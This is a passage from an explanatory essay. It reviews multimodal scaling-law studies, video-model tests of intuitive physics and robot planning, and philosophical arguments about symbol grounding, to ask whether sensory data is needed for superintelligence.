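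The experiment covered two kinds of network. A dense network uses all its shared parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, so the network can hold far more parameters than it uses for each token. The one tested had 16 times as many experts as it activated per token.

In dense networks, the best amount of training data grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision, so no single model size is best for both. With a thousand times as much compute, a developer would want 39 times as much text and a model 26 times as large for language, but 78 times as much visual data and a model only 13 times as large for vision.

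Tong and colleagues express the conflict by relating data to model size. Since N_opt ∝ C^a, the compute that goes with a given size is C ∝ N^(1/a). Putting this into D_opt ∝ C^b gives D_opt ∝ N^(b/a), and therefore:

- language: D_opt ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) ≈ N^1.13
- vision: D_opt ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) ≈ N^1.70

Dividing the vision result by the language result gives a ratio that grows as N^0.57. If the model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, vision's data requirement relative to language's rises by a factor of 100^0.57, or about 14. At 1 trillion parameters, it has risen by a factor of 1,000^0.57, or about 51. Both factors are relative to the ratio at 1 billion parameters, so they don't tell us how many image tokens a model needs for every text token.

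The multiples are also sensitive to small errors in the two data exponents. If each exponent were off by 0.01, the multiple of 51 could be anywhere from about 24 to 121, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20 billion text tokens and 20 billion visual tokens. At 1 trillion parameters, it would need 48 trillion text tokens and about 2.5 quadrillion visual ones. The visual tokens would amount to roughly half a year of YouTube uploads at 24 frames a second, or 12 years of them at one frame a second. Processing them would take about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, compared with 3 × 10²⁶ for the text, so compute could become the obstacle well before raw footage does. Tong and colleagues similarly conclude that, at 1 trillion parameters, meeting vision's needs would take more data and compute than developers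 now use to pretrain language models. A developer unwilling to use that much must either train the model too little on vision or train it more on language than is efficient.

Mixture-of-experts networks reduce the conflict. Their data exponents were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, and the same derivation gives a relative requirement that grows as about N^0.34, where N counts only the active parameters. From 1 billion to 1 trillion active parameters, the requirement grows about 10 times, not 51. The gap narrows because language's data requirement grows faster with model size, while vision's exponent also rises slightly. A developer who is running out of text would therefore face a smaller imbalance but need more text.

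The routers' behaviour fits the same pattern, in which language seems to benefit more from extra parameters and vision more from extra examples. In a network with 256 experts per layer, most experts specialised in text and far fewer in vision, even though the training objective included a term to encourage equal use of all experts.

### A second set of exponents

A few months later, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found quite different values in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. Their models, also mixture-of-experts networks, trained on up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion tokens from captioned images and illustrated documents. For text, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.65 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.35, so most of a larger budget should go to a larger model.

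| Study | Network and data | Size exponent (a) | Data exponent (b) | Increase in data for 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Dense, language | 0.47 | 0.53 | 39 times |
| Tong and colleagues | Dense, vision | 0.37 | 0.63 | 78 times |
| Tong and colleagues | Mixture of experts, language | 0.41 | 0.59 | 59 times |
| Tong and colleagues | Mixture of experts, vision | 0.36 | 0.64 | 83 times |
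| Wu and colleagues | Mixture of experts, text | about 0.65 | about 0.35 | 11 times |
| Wu and colleagues | Mixture of experts, multimodal (1 token per 10 of text) | 0.686 | 0.314 | 9 times |
| Wu and colleagues | Mixture of experts, multimodal (3 tokens per 10 of text) | 0.622 | 0.378 | 14 times |

The results are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues used error on training data while Tong and colleagues used held-out data, and the two groups prepared images and counted compute differently. But the disagreement is large even for text, where both groups studied next-token prediction, which is a reason for caution about treating such exponents as facts about language or vision in general. Even the claim that training on visual data takes more data than training on text is only partly supported. Wu and colleagues found that the multimodal data exponent was slightly below the text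 exponent when images were rare and slightly above it when they were more common.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much extra compute is needed to add images without making the model worse at predicting text. For each mixture, they fitted a curve of text error against compute and used it to find the compute needed to match the error of a model trained on text alone. With 1, 2 and 3 multimodal tokens for every 10 text tokens, the compute needed rose by 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9%. Adding those tokens while keeping the same model size and amount of text would raise compute by 10%, 20% and 30%, which is more than enough according to the fit.

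This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add sight to a language model, but much less informative about a model that learns mainly from the senses. Even in the mixture with the most multimodal data, only 23% of the tokens were multimodal, and some of those were text. The fit also assumes that the developer can choose a new model size for each mixture, so a model of fixed size might not recover its text performance.

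### Can text tokens stand in for visual ones?

If text could supply most of what a network must learn about images, the large visual data requirements would matter less. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) measured this kind of substitution in models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. It compared early fusion, which includes images in training from the start, with late fusion, which trains on text first and adds images later.

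Their law splits the error into a part that falls steadily with useful data and a part that reflects the shock of changing the mixture:

L = L₀ + A / D_base^α ± shift

D_base is a weighted count of tokens. Each token of the type the researchers are testing counts as 1, and each token of another type counts as w, its exchange rate. For predicting image captions, w was 0.013 for text, so about 77 text tokens helped as much as one caption token. For documents that mix paragraphs with pictures, w was 1.34, so text was a full substitute. This is probably because such documents resemble ordinary web pages, while captions are short and depend heavily on the picture. Text can therefore replace multimodal data when the task is mostly about text, but a network learns very little from it about what a particular image shows.

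The shift term depends on when images enter training. With a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens, introducing images late (late fusion) gave lower caption error, and introducing them early (early fusion) gave lower text error. In the most extreme late schedule, the model trained only on captions at the end, and its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed. Late fusion's caption advantage shrank from 0.159 at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at 1 billion, and Liew and colleagues estimate that it falls roughly as N^−0.5, where N is the number of parameters. The text penalty hardly changed with size. They conclude that larger models should see images from the beginning, which fits the view that sensory data should be a basic part of training. However, the estimate comes from small models, and they warn that the fitted constants may not carry over to other data or designs.

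### What would it take to extrapolate to superintelligence?

Predicting superintelligence from these laws would require extrapolating them far beyond the experiments. Tong and colleagues report results at 10²¹ operations, and the trillion-parameter example above would take about 15 million times as many. The trend could remain a straight line on a logarithmic plot over that range, but a bend too slight to detect in the experiments would greatly change the forecast. The extrapolation also assumes that additional data would be as informative as the first batch, so new video would have to show new kinds of events rather than more footage of the same ones.

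Even if a model's error fell exactly as predicted, the laws also wouldn't identify the point at which it surpassed human understanding of the visual world. Gwern's comparison for text at least includes a human score, but there is no similar score for the visual error in these experiments, because people can't report the direction from random noise to a clean image.

None of these three studies trained on sensory data without language, which is a further problem for the strict claim about sensory data. Tong and colleagues' main scaling experiments, and those of Liew and colleagues, converted images into vectors using SigLIP 2, which its developers had trained with text descriptions. Even the vision-only comparison in Tong and colleagues' scaling study involved learning to produce images from captions. The vision exponents also come from tests on still images and may not hold for video. In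 *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that cutting video into tokens and predicting them "doesn't work that well".

The extrapolation depends above all on the assumption that lower prediction error means more general ability. Liew and colleagues tested a modest version of this, that lower error means better test scores, and it failed for vision. They compared 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same total amount of data on different schedules. Delaying the images until after about 25 billion tokens of text lowered the caption error from 0.966 to 0.903, but scores on two image question-answering tests barely moved, from 0.706 to 0.709 and from 0.413 to 0.416. The text results fit the assumption. The delay raised text error from 3.03 to 3.16, and the score on a test of choosing sensible continuations fell from 0.486 to 0.457.

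Liew and colleagues suggest that questions about images require both sight and language, so a gain in one can't make up for a loss in the other. When they increased model size from 300 million to 1 billion parameters, both kinds of prediction error fell and the visual scores generally improved. So prediction error may still be a fair guide when a model improves at both together. A model trained only on sensory data would have no text error to improve, and couldn't take these tests without first learning to read the questions.

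## What have models trained on images, video and robot data learned?

A model trained only on video can't read questions, so researchers often test it the way psychologists test babies. Infants tend to look longer at events that break the laws of physics, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. With a video model, researchers can measure prediction error instead of looking time. If the model has learned that hidden objects still exist, its predictions should be worse for the vanishing ball than for one that reappears.

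### Physics tests based on surprise

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives a few frames of a clip and predicts the next ones. A JEPA model predicts a summary of them, and other models predict the pixels.
2. Software measures the distance between the prediction and what the clip really shows. Researchers call this distance the model's surprise.
3. They repeat this along the whole clip and average the results.
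4. They do the same for a matching clip in which something impossible happens. The model is right if the impossible clip has the higher average.

A model that guesses will be right half the time.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) gave this test to V-JEPA, the video version of LeCun's design. The model picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, which had to state which clip was impossible.

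V-JEPA did best on questions about a single object, such as whether it still exists when hidden. It was close to chance on questions about collisions and about whether solid objects can pass through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a harder test with photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in it, and either carries straight on or changes course. Carrying straight on is possible only without the brick, so a model gains nothing by always rating one kind of motion as more surprising.

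The models scored much lower on the new test. V-JEPA fell from 98.3% on the original IntPhys to 53.8%, and Nvidia's Cosmos model fell from 85.4% to 49.4%. V-JEPA 2 did best, at 57.5%, while people scored 96.4%. These figures overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

Limited memory may explain part of the collapse. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, and the clips in IntPhys 2 last about ten. If the frames showing the ball are no longer in the model's input, the model has no information from which to predict that the ball will reappear. Researchers can cover a longer stretch by skipping frames, but then the model gets less information about how things move.

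### Does more video help?

Garrido and colleagues also tested whether the amount of video matters. They trained V-JEPA on progressively smaller samples of HowTo100M, a collection of about 15 years of tutorial videos. They kept the computation fixed, so models with less footage went through it more times. The smallest sample was 128 hours, and the model trained on it went through it about 2,000 times. That model still chose correctly in over 70% of pairs on every property tested, and they found that dataset size made no meaningful difference.

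A network can apparently learn that objects persist from only 128 hours of video, about as long as a small child is awake in 12 days. This helps the case for sensory training, but if a thousand times more video hardly improves the score, the experiment doesn't support the idea that understanding of physics grows with data. The type of video mattered more than the amount. A model trained only on short clips of people moving objects by hand did little better than chance, while training on tutorials worked best.

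Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, measured the effect of scale on a different set of abilities, recognising actions and objects. They trained a small classifier on top of the unchanged pretrained network and measured its average accuracy on six standard tests. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average by 1.0 point. Increasing the model from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points, and training for longer added 0.8. With longer clips and sharper images as well, the average reached 88.2%, 4.0 points above the starting model. In a separate comparison, selecting the more useful scenes from a large YouTube collection raised accuracy by 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in videos did.

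A defender of scale can fairly reply that these networks are tiny next to current language models. In the scaling formula, adding data does not reduce the error that comes from a model being small. One ability did clearly improve with size. Assran and colleagues tested models on predicting what a cook would do one second later. The score for including the right action among five guesses rose from 32.7% at 300 million parameters to 38.0% at 1 billion, and sharper images raised it to 39.7%. The best earlier system, which had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%.

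### Video from children's head cameras

Perhaps models have had the wrong video rather than too little. Internet footage consists largely of edited clips that other people chose to film, whereas a child sees a continuous stream from its own point of view. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this idea by training V-JEPA on SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore at home between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They compared it with three other models on IntPhys 2:

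| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE (predicts pixels) | The same collection | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

Su and colleagues put the children's footage at 0.01% of the data used to train V-JEPA 2, though 472 hours out of 1.73 million is nearer 0.03%. Their abstract on the NeurIPS conference site, *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, describes the results as comparable, but the scores are comparable because none of the models can do the task. Guessing on the test's 506 pairs would usually give a score between about 46% and 54%, and all four results lie in that range, so the test can't show which data are better.

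The result for V-JEPA 2 is more informative, because it was trained on thousands of times more video than the others with no measurable gain. It scored 52% here and 57.5% in the study by Bordes and colleagues, which shows how much the choice of settings can affect a score. The models also differed in size and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that their study is a limited test of whether a child's experience is enough. The recordings amount to about 3% of the 16,000 hours that a child is awake by the age of four. They also leave out what the child was doing. A toddler knows when it has pushed a cup, but a network that sees only the video has to work out which movements the child caused. Su and colleagues suspect that this missing information matters, and they recommend datasets that also record the child's movements.

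### What does a surprise score measure?

All of these results assume that a high prediction error means the model has detected something physically wrong, but the clip might be difficult to predict for another reason. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that researchers usually average the error over large parts of the picture or long stretches of time, which makes it hard to tell whether the model reacted to the violation or to something else in the scene.

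Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this directly. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. For each, they made one clip in which the sphere stopped at platform height and another in which it kept falling. Stopping in mid-air over the opening and falling through the platform are both physically impossible. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform beneath it.

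One plausible explanation is that the model mostly extends the last movement, as in the earlier example of the falling glass, so it has trouble predicting sudden stops. A model that worked this way would score 50% on IntPhys 2, close to V-JEPA 2's actual score, because in each set of four clips the same motion is possible once and impossible once. But the original IntPhys also uses sets of four, so this shortcut can't explain V-JEPA's 98% there.

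Hristov and colleagues also chose the error threshold that best separated possible from impossible clips in one group of scenes, then applied it to new scenes. The threshold gave the right answer 53.9% of the time and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible. The study is a preprint whose three authors list schools as their affiliations, so it needs replication. Their code is public, and the experiment is simple enough to repeat.

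A model may contain information about physics that its prediction error doesn't reveal. Researchers look for it by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell possible events from impossible ones. When Hristov and colleagues did this with V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2, the classifier was right about 58% of the time, but the same method identified changes in a clip's appearance with 98% accuracy. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% for a wider range of models, including three that generate video. The video generators did about as well as models of the V-JEPA type, which is some evidence against LeCun's view that predicting pixels is the main obstacle.

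### Video models that solve visual puzzles

Models that generate video can be tested more directly, since researchers can give them a picture of a problem and see whether they draw the solution. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues did this in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) with Veo 3, a model from their own company, Google DeepMind. Veo 3 turns an opening image and a written instruction into an eight-second video. The researchers argue that video models could become general-purpose tools for vision, as language models did for text, because these models can do many tasks that nobody trained them for.

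Wiedemer and colleagues analysed 18,384 videos. In a broad survey of 62 tasks, they made 12 attempts at most tasks and judged the results themselves. They then measured seven tasks more carefully. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing the outlines of objects, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. When it had to separate up to nine animals from their background and line them up in a row, it showed the right number in up to 93% of cases. It succeeded 78% of the time at sliding a red circle to a green one through a 5 by 5 maze without crossing a wall, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier.

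The last three percentages count a problem as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. This makes a large difference. If a model solved every maze on 14% of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%

Veo 3's result doesn't by itself show that it can solve a maze reliably, because someone still has to check the ten videos and pick a correct one. Software can do this for mazes, but the figure still depends on repeated sampling and a verifier, both of which belong to the step-by-step reasoning side of the debate.

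Veo 3's videos may also be a form of step-by-step reasoning. Wiedemer and colleagues call the sequence of frames a "chain-of-frames", comparing it to a chain-of-thought, because the model changes the picture a little at a time until it reaches the answer. If they are right, Veo 3 is only weak evidence that sensory training can do without step-by-step reasoning.

It is also unclear how much of the ability comes from video. A language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But they found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image alone. Results also depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. When the model had to complete random patterns symmetrically, the best wording beat the worst by 64 percentage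 points. Veo 3 is an impressive improvement on Veo 2, but the two products may differ in more than the amount of training data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

### Nearly identical scenes with opposite outcomes

A convincing video of a falling box doesn't show that the model can predict whether a box will fall. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures this ability with 300 pairs of almost identical images in which a small difference reverses what happens next. In one pair, a box sits slightly less than halfway over the edge of a table in the first image and slightly more than halfway over in the second. The model has to generate a video from each image, with the box staying in the first and falling in the second. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

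The best of 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of pairs on average. It solved 31.3% of the pairs based on realistic scenes, but no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs, in which only the object's position differed.

Models can do worse than guessing because they usually draw the same outcome twice. They did so on 89% of simulated pairs with a clear result, which meant at least one drawing in each of those pairs was wrong. If they assigned the two outcomes at random in the other 11%, they would solve about 5.5% of all pairs. The best score is almost the same, so there is little sign that the models used the object's position.

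Luo and colleagues checked this with rows of four images that differ in equal steps. For example, a box might extend over the edge by 38%, 46%, 54% and 62% of its width. Only the step from 46% to 54%, the decisive one, should change the outcome. For each model, they measured how often the prediction changed on decisive steps and subtracted how often it changed on the other steps. For all 11 video models the difference was between −0.07 and +0.07, and none was distinguishable from zero. A small Gemini model that looked at the same images and answered in words changed its answer on 61% of the decisive steps and 15% of the others, a difference of +0.46.

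Bigger and newer video models scored barely higher. Within Nvidia's Cosmos family, average scores rose from 10.3% for an older model to 13.7% for the largest new one. A version of the Wan model with extra training on visual reasoning scored 14.0%, the same as the version without it. This is the most direct evidence against the view that more video training of the current kind will lead to an understanding of physics. Still, Luo and colleagues compared finished products that differ in many ways, rather than training a series of models on increasing amounts of video.

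Some of the failure comes from difficulty drawing the outcome rather than understanding what would happen. Even when Luo and colleagues included the correct outcome in the instruction, the best model scored 73.7%, up from 18.3%. The scoring was also strict, since a video counted as wrong if the two Gemini models judging it disagreed or found it unclear. But neither point explains why the predictions depended so little on where the box was.

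The images contained the information needed. Gemini 4 Argon, a language model that accepts pictures, solved 87.3% of the real-scene pairs when it answered directly in words, and 93.3% when Luo and colleagues let it write and run code to measure the picture first. The gain was larger on 480 simulated images, mostly close to the tipping point, where accuracy rose from 74.2% to over 99%. Adding a full physics simulation after the measurement made almost no further difference.

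These comparisons pose problems for both sides. A system trained on language as well as images did far better than specialised video models even when it answered in a single pass, so deliberation doesn't explain most of the gap. But near the tipping point, where a few pixels decide the answer, the system eliminated nearly all its remaining errors by taking the time to measure. None of the 11 video models uses the JEPA design, so LeCun could also attribute their failure to pixel prediction.

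### Choosing actions with a learned world model

A prediction is more useful if it takes into account what the system does. Tong and colleagues gave their networks four images from a robot's camera and a written description of a movement, such as a distance and a turn, and trained them to predict the next view. They wanted to know whether the networks learned this skill from navigation data or from general training.

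The ability to plan routes came mostly from general training. A network trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of ordinary video planned better routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Adding text or captioned images also helped, though less than video. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Performance stopped improving noticeably once that share reached about 1%.

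This is one of the better results for sensory training, because the network learned something it could use for acting from video with no record of anyone's actions. However, one per cent of 200 billion tokens is still 2 billion. The task is also narrow, since the network has to predict nearby views in a few collections of robot recordings, and performance on a skill that is easy to learn will stop improving early.

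Assran and colleagues went further and controlled real robot arms. They first trained V-JEPA 2 on internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This second network predicts how the summary of the scene will change after a given movement. To make the robot do something, they give the system a picture of the goal, and it chooses each movement as follows:

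1. It generates 800 random candidate movements.
2. For each one, the network predicts the summary of the resulting scene.
3. Software measures how far each prediction is from the summary of the goal picture.
4. It keeps the best candidates and generates new ones that resemble them, and it repeats this for ten rounds.
5. The robot makes the winning movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

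Each movement therefore takes up to 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds. The table compares the results with Octo, a model that learned from over a million robot recordings and produces movements directly by imitation. Each figure averages results from two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with search | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
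| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Neither laboratory appears in the training data, so the system coped with new surroundings, though with help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Without the intermediate pictures, the system would have to plan further ahead, which would let its errors build up and make the number of possible plans grow exponentially.

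The systems in both experiments choose actions by searching over a model's predictions. Tong and colleagues' system compares 120 candidate routes at a time, looking eight steps ahead. This search is a wordless form of deliberation, so neither result is evidence that sensory training works without deliberation. If anything, the comparison with Octo suggests that search helps, although the two systems also differ in design and training data.

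Search is of little use with a poor model, though. Assran and colleagues applied the same method to a version of Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video. It failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. The comparison isn't equal, because the search with Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates. Even so, each movement took four minutes, so a single pick-and-place attempt would take over an hour.

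### How do the best results compare with people?

Models trained mainly on video have matched people on only one of these physics tests, the original IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did at least as well as human volunteers on every property in the private test set of IntPhys. The scenes in that test are simple, and V-JEPA is close to chance on IntPhys 2.

In 2025, people scored 92.4% and V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% on the part of IntPhys 2 whose answers Bordes and colleagues kept private. The language models tested that year scored around 50% to 56%, and newer systems have since replaced them. In 2026, classifiers trained on models' internal activity reached about 68% at best, even though they learned from labelled examples and the human volunteers had none of the impossible events explained to them.

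By November 2026, the strongest results on physical prediction came from systems that combine images with language. Gemini 4 Argon, using code to measure the picture, scored 93.3% on real-scene pairs, about three times the best video model's score. In robotics, V-JEPA 2 failed to grasp a cup in about a third of its attempts, while a person would rarely drop one in the same task.

These are also very low standards for judging a route to superintelligence. Infants under a year old expect hidden objects to persist, and most adults can tell when a box is about to fall off a table.

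## Is sensory data needed for superintelligence at all?

Superintelligence might require sensory training even if sensory training alone can't produce it. People who think it does usually argue that words mean something only because they connect to things that someone has seen or handled, so a machine trained only on text manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it.

### The symbol grounding problem

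In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He illustrated it with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, an example retold in the Blog of the APA's *I, Large Language Model* (2025). Every definition is made of more unfamiliar words, so the learner can keep looking words up forever without finding out what any of them refers to.

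Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They distinguish form (the marks or sounds of a language) from meaning, which relates those forms to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

Their best-known example is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and that they have only some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

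The example predicts a failure that people can check for. GPT-2, the language model that Bender and Koller tried, gave useless replies to the bear message, but today's chatbots give sensible ones. One reason is that they learn from far more text than the octopus does, and that text includes a great deal of advice about bears. If the islanders exchanged 10,000 words a day for ten years, the octopus would overhear about 37 million words, roughly a millionth of the text in a current model's training data.

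Bender and Koller can reply that a good answer doesn't prove understanding, and that current chatbots learn from more than raw text. The first reply matters less here than in philosophy, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. A system that outperformed every scientist would qualify whether or not it understood its own words. Anyone making the grounding argument must therefore also show that a lack of grounding would eventually limit what the system can do.

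### Could a mind think without ever sensing?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reduces the argument that language models lack genuine thought to two premises. The first is that language models lack senses, and the second is that genuine thought requires them. He thinks the first may be false, since text input might count as a kind of sense, but he mainly disputes the second.

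Chalmers asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. It might start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The description doesn't seem contradictory. Chalmers argues that we should accept that such a being is possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't, such as that all thinking is built from sensory images.

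He then finds the same weakness in each candidate theory. *Some* thoughts plausibly depend on the senses, the body or the environment, and the concept of red probably does depend on vision. But a pure thinker is ruled out only if *all* thoughts depend on these things, and the evidence that the concept of two depends on vision is poor. Even Aristotle and Aquinas, who held that human thought needs the senses, allowed that angels could think without them.

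A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp the concepts of red, loud or painful, or know how to ride a bicycle, and it could have only a mathematical conception of space. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him. Chalmers argues that adding language would provide that connection. A machine that reads text tracing back to people who met or saw Obama is causally connected to him in the same way as a person who knows him only from newspapers. Language wouldn't give the machine a full grasp of colour, though. A system without sight could use the word "red" knowledgeably, but only by relying on people who can see.

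This is a good answer to the claim that thought without senses is impossible. It's much weaker as a forecast, because showing that a pure thinker is possible doesn't show whether training on text would produce one, or how capable it would be. Chalmers says explicitly that he isn't arguing that language models can think.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes a position in between. It counts an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, predictive power, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience. It argues that motivation requires grounding, because an agent that only manipulates symbols has no basis for preferring one state of its environment to another. Prediction doesn't require it, since language models already predict text extremely well. The environment can be digital, so the agent needs no body. On this account, a program that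 edits software and checks whether the tests pass could be grounded without ever processing an image. The argument for grounding depends largely on including motivation in the definition of intelligence, which Bostrom's definition doesn't do explicitly.

### What do people born blind know about colour and space?

Psychologists can test part of the grounding claim on people. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* calls the role of sensory and bodily experience in understanding language a major research question in psycholinguistics. People blind from birth are an obvious group to study, since everything they know about colour must come from other people or from reasoning.

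In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had apparently learned from conversation why things have the colours they do better than they had learned the individual facts. This is nearly the reverse of what the philosopher John Locke thought, which was that blind people could memorise facts about colour but not understand it.

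Landau, Gleitman and Spelke (1981), in *Spatial knowledge and geometric representation in a child blind from birth*, studied how a two-and-a-half-year-old girl understood space. They led her from one object to each of several others, and she could then find her way directly between two of those others, though she had never walked that path. To do this, she had to combine the distances and angles of the routes she knew. She evidently understood the room's geometry without ever having seen it.

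This is strong evidence that vision isn't necessary for abstract knowledge of space, but it doesn't show that people can do without senses altogether. The girl learned the layout by walking, so she had information from her muscles, joints and sense of balance. She also inherited a brain that evolved in animals with eyes. Helen Keller's case doesn't show it either. She was deaf and blind, but Chalmers points out that she had touch, smell, taste and bodily senses, and that she wasn't born deaf or blind. He knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think.

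The colour results are more relevant to language models, because touch and hearing reveal almost nothing about colour. The blind participants seem to have learned about it from sighted people through language. But they already had a rich understanding of objects to connect that knowledge to, and a model trained on text has to get that understanding from text as well.

### How text carries information about the visible world

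A model can learn about colour from text because how people write about colours depends on how colours look. Orange turns up in descriptions of sunsets and autumn leaves, as red and yellow do, and blue turns up with different things. A network trained to predict such text does better if it represents orange as between red and yellow. Chalmers cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and others suggesting that language models trained on text about colours or directions arrange them in nearly the same pattern as models also trained on images.

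The distances between colours don't determine which colour is which. Rotating an evenly spaced colour wheel by a third of a turn would keep every distance the same but put red where green had been. A few labelled examples could be enough to fix the wheel's orientation, though, which would identify the other colours too. This suggests that a model with extensive training on text might need only a little sensory data to connect what it knows to images.

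For *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100 controlled experiments. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, then connected them to an image encoder and tested them on questions about pictures. The models' ability to reason about pictures came mainly from text that involves reasoning, such as program code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept improving with more such text. Text that describes how things look was also important, but its benefit levelled off quickly. The ability to perceive what is in a picture came from a broad range of text, and it depended more than reasoning did on the image encoder and the later visual training. So models seem to learn much of visual reasoning from text, but less of perception.

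*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. To test this, the researchers took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and did the same for its caption with a language model. They then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models produced more matches with vision models.

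The agreement was still low, with a highest score of about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the overlap is real, but Huh and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or just poor agreement. They also acknowledged that some information exists in only one medium, since no caption conveys everything in a picture.

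Critics have since narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout disappeared, though agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the match weakens substantially when models are compared on millions of items instead of about a thousand. Two models can match on a thousand pictures by grouping dogs with dogs, but matching on millions requires them to pair the dogs that look most alike, and captions rarely include that detail.

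Tong and colleagues argue for visual training by comparing language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who have learned to describe shadows on a wall without seeing the objects that cast them. The evidence so far fits a position between their view and the Platonic hypothesis. Text preserves the broad categories of the visible world and much of what people think about it, but loses most of the fine detail.

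### Does visual training improve language ability?

If sensory data supplied an understanding that text lacks, a model that also trains on images should become better at tasks in words. Researchers can check this by training two otherwise similar models, one of them without images, and comparing their predictions of ordinary text. They usually report the result as perplexity, which they calculate from the average prediction error per token, L:

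perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 13 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

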